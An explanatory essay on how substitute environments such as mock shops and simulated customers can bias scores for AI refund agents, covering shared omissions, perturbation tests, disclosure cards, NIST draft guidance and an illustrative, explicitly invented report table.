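Suppose three teams build mock shops from the same documentation, and the refund agent scores 78%, 80% and 81% on them. The documentation doesn't mention orders that arrive in several parcels, so none of the mocks includes them. In the real shop, a quarter of returns involve such orders, and the agent fails all of them. If it passes 80% of the others, it scores 0.75 × 80% = 60% overall. The three mock scores are within 3 points of each other, but each is about 20 points too high. A fourth mock built from the same documentation would probably give a similar score.

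The Singapore and Korean setups could share errors in this way. Both used the same language model to play the user and grade the runs, so if that model was an unusually helpful user, both sets of scores would be too high. Laskar and colleagues' five judges all put GPT-5.4 first, but they read the same conversations, produced with the same mock tools and simulated customer. Their agreement is evidence about the judging, but it can't show whether the tools were faulty.

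Substitutes built from different sources are less likely to share an omission. One mock shop could be based on the documentation, another on the logs, and a third on what staff say goes wrong. Different language models could play the customers. A deliberately pessimistic mock, with every known obstacle at the highest plausible rate, also helps. An agent that still passes 75% of cases on that mock gives a buyer more reassurance than one that passes 80% on three easy mocks. Obstacles that nobody has thought of will still be missing.

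Evaluators can also make small random changes to an existing mock. Zhang and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a test that multiplies the numbers in tool replies by random factors, typically changing them by 1%, 5% or 10%. It would compare 50 altered runs of each task with 50 ordinary ones. In the refund example, changing the price would also change the correct refund, so the grader would have to recalculate it. The test would show whether the score depends on small details of the mock, but it would not add the missing parcels.

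### What to disclose

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters as much as the model, and they want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" covering execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Their example card takes seven lines, but another team would need the full 25-line description of the same scaffold to repeat the experiment.

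The card's minimum fields cover the list of tools and the format of their errors, but not whether the tools are real or who plays the customer. The Singapore and Korean institutes disclosed both, along with their limits, the number of runs and the runs they excluded. They also reported how often a safety criterion did not apply because the agent never got far enough. This happened with 19.1% of the criteria for Model C on Korea's own tasks in Korea's setup. A capability report could state how many runs included a failed payment, so readers know whether the test covered recovery at all. The institutes' report doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them.

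Official guidance is less specific about substitutes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents as a step towards voluntary practices. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a summary in French, the draft covers setting objectives, running the evaluation and analysing the results. In it, NIST emphasises external validity, asks evaluators to record settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed budget. These details make a test easier to repeat, but if the test uses a faulty mock, the repeat will have the same fault.

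NIST AI 800-3, a companion document on statistical uncertainty, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, according to Executive Gov. If the refund agent passes 92 of 115 tasks, the margin of error for similar tasks in the same mock shop is about 7 points either way. That margin excludes substitution error, and a report should state this beside the figure.

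The international network of government AI institutes published its own advice in July 2026, but it does not cover agent evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It refers readers to NIST's AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR for scaffold design and sandbox configuration. NIST also took comments on a broader evaluation framework, AI 200-2, until 6 October (NIST, 2026).

A short report on the refund agent could combine the seven parts of Zhang and colleagues' card with details of the substitutes. The entries here are invented:

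| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Success at returns and exchanges in a mock shop, with one model and scaffold |
| Execution | Local server with no internet access; at most 60 steps and 500,000 tokens per run |
| Tools | 15 mock tools written from the shop's documentation; no random failures |
| Context | Full policy and conversation, with no summaries |
| Scheduling | Up to three retries for searches, none for refunds |
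| Observability | All calls, replies and final records saved |
| Verification | A program checks the final records and the amounts quoted to the customer |
| Governance | The agent can issue refunds without human approval |
| Customer | A language model with written instructions |
| Audit | 60 malformed calls exposed two faults, since fixed; 24 runs discarded and repeated |
| Replay | The mock matched the shop on 255 of 300 logged calls; 40 of the 45 mismatches involved orders in several parcels |
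| Human check | A new employee completed 28 of 30 tasks; the other two had missing information, since added |
| Sensitivity | 78% to 81% on three mocks, all written from the same documentation |
| Not covered | Orders in several parcels (a quarter of real returns), payment failures, real customers |
| Score | 92 of 115 tasks (80%), ±7 points for the choice of tasks only |

The replay row matters most because the logs came from outside the documentation and exposed an omission that all three mocks shared. A buyer can use the last two rows to work out a range for the agent's success rate. The rate would be 60% if the agent fails every order with several parcels, and 0.75 × 80% + 25% = 85% if it handles all of them. Payment failures and real customers could lower either figure.

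Companies may not want to publish everything on such a list. Laskar and colleagues released simplified versions of their prompts and withheld the ones used in production, so outsiders can't rebuild or check the 281 mock tools. A company could still replay logged calls and publish how many of the mocks' replies matched the logged ones, and which kinds of call produced the mismatches, without revealing any customer's data.
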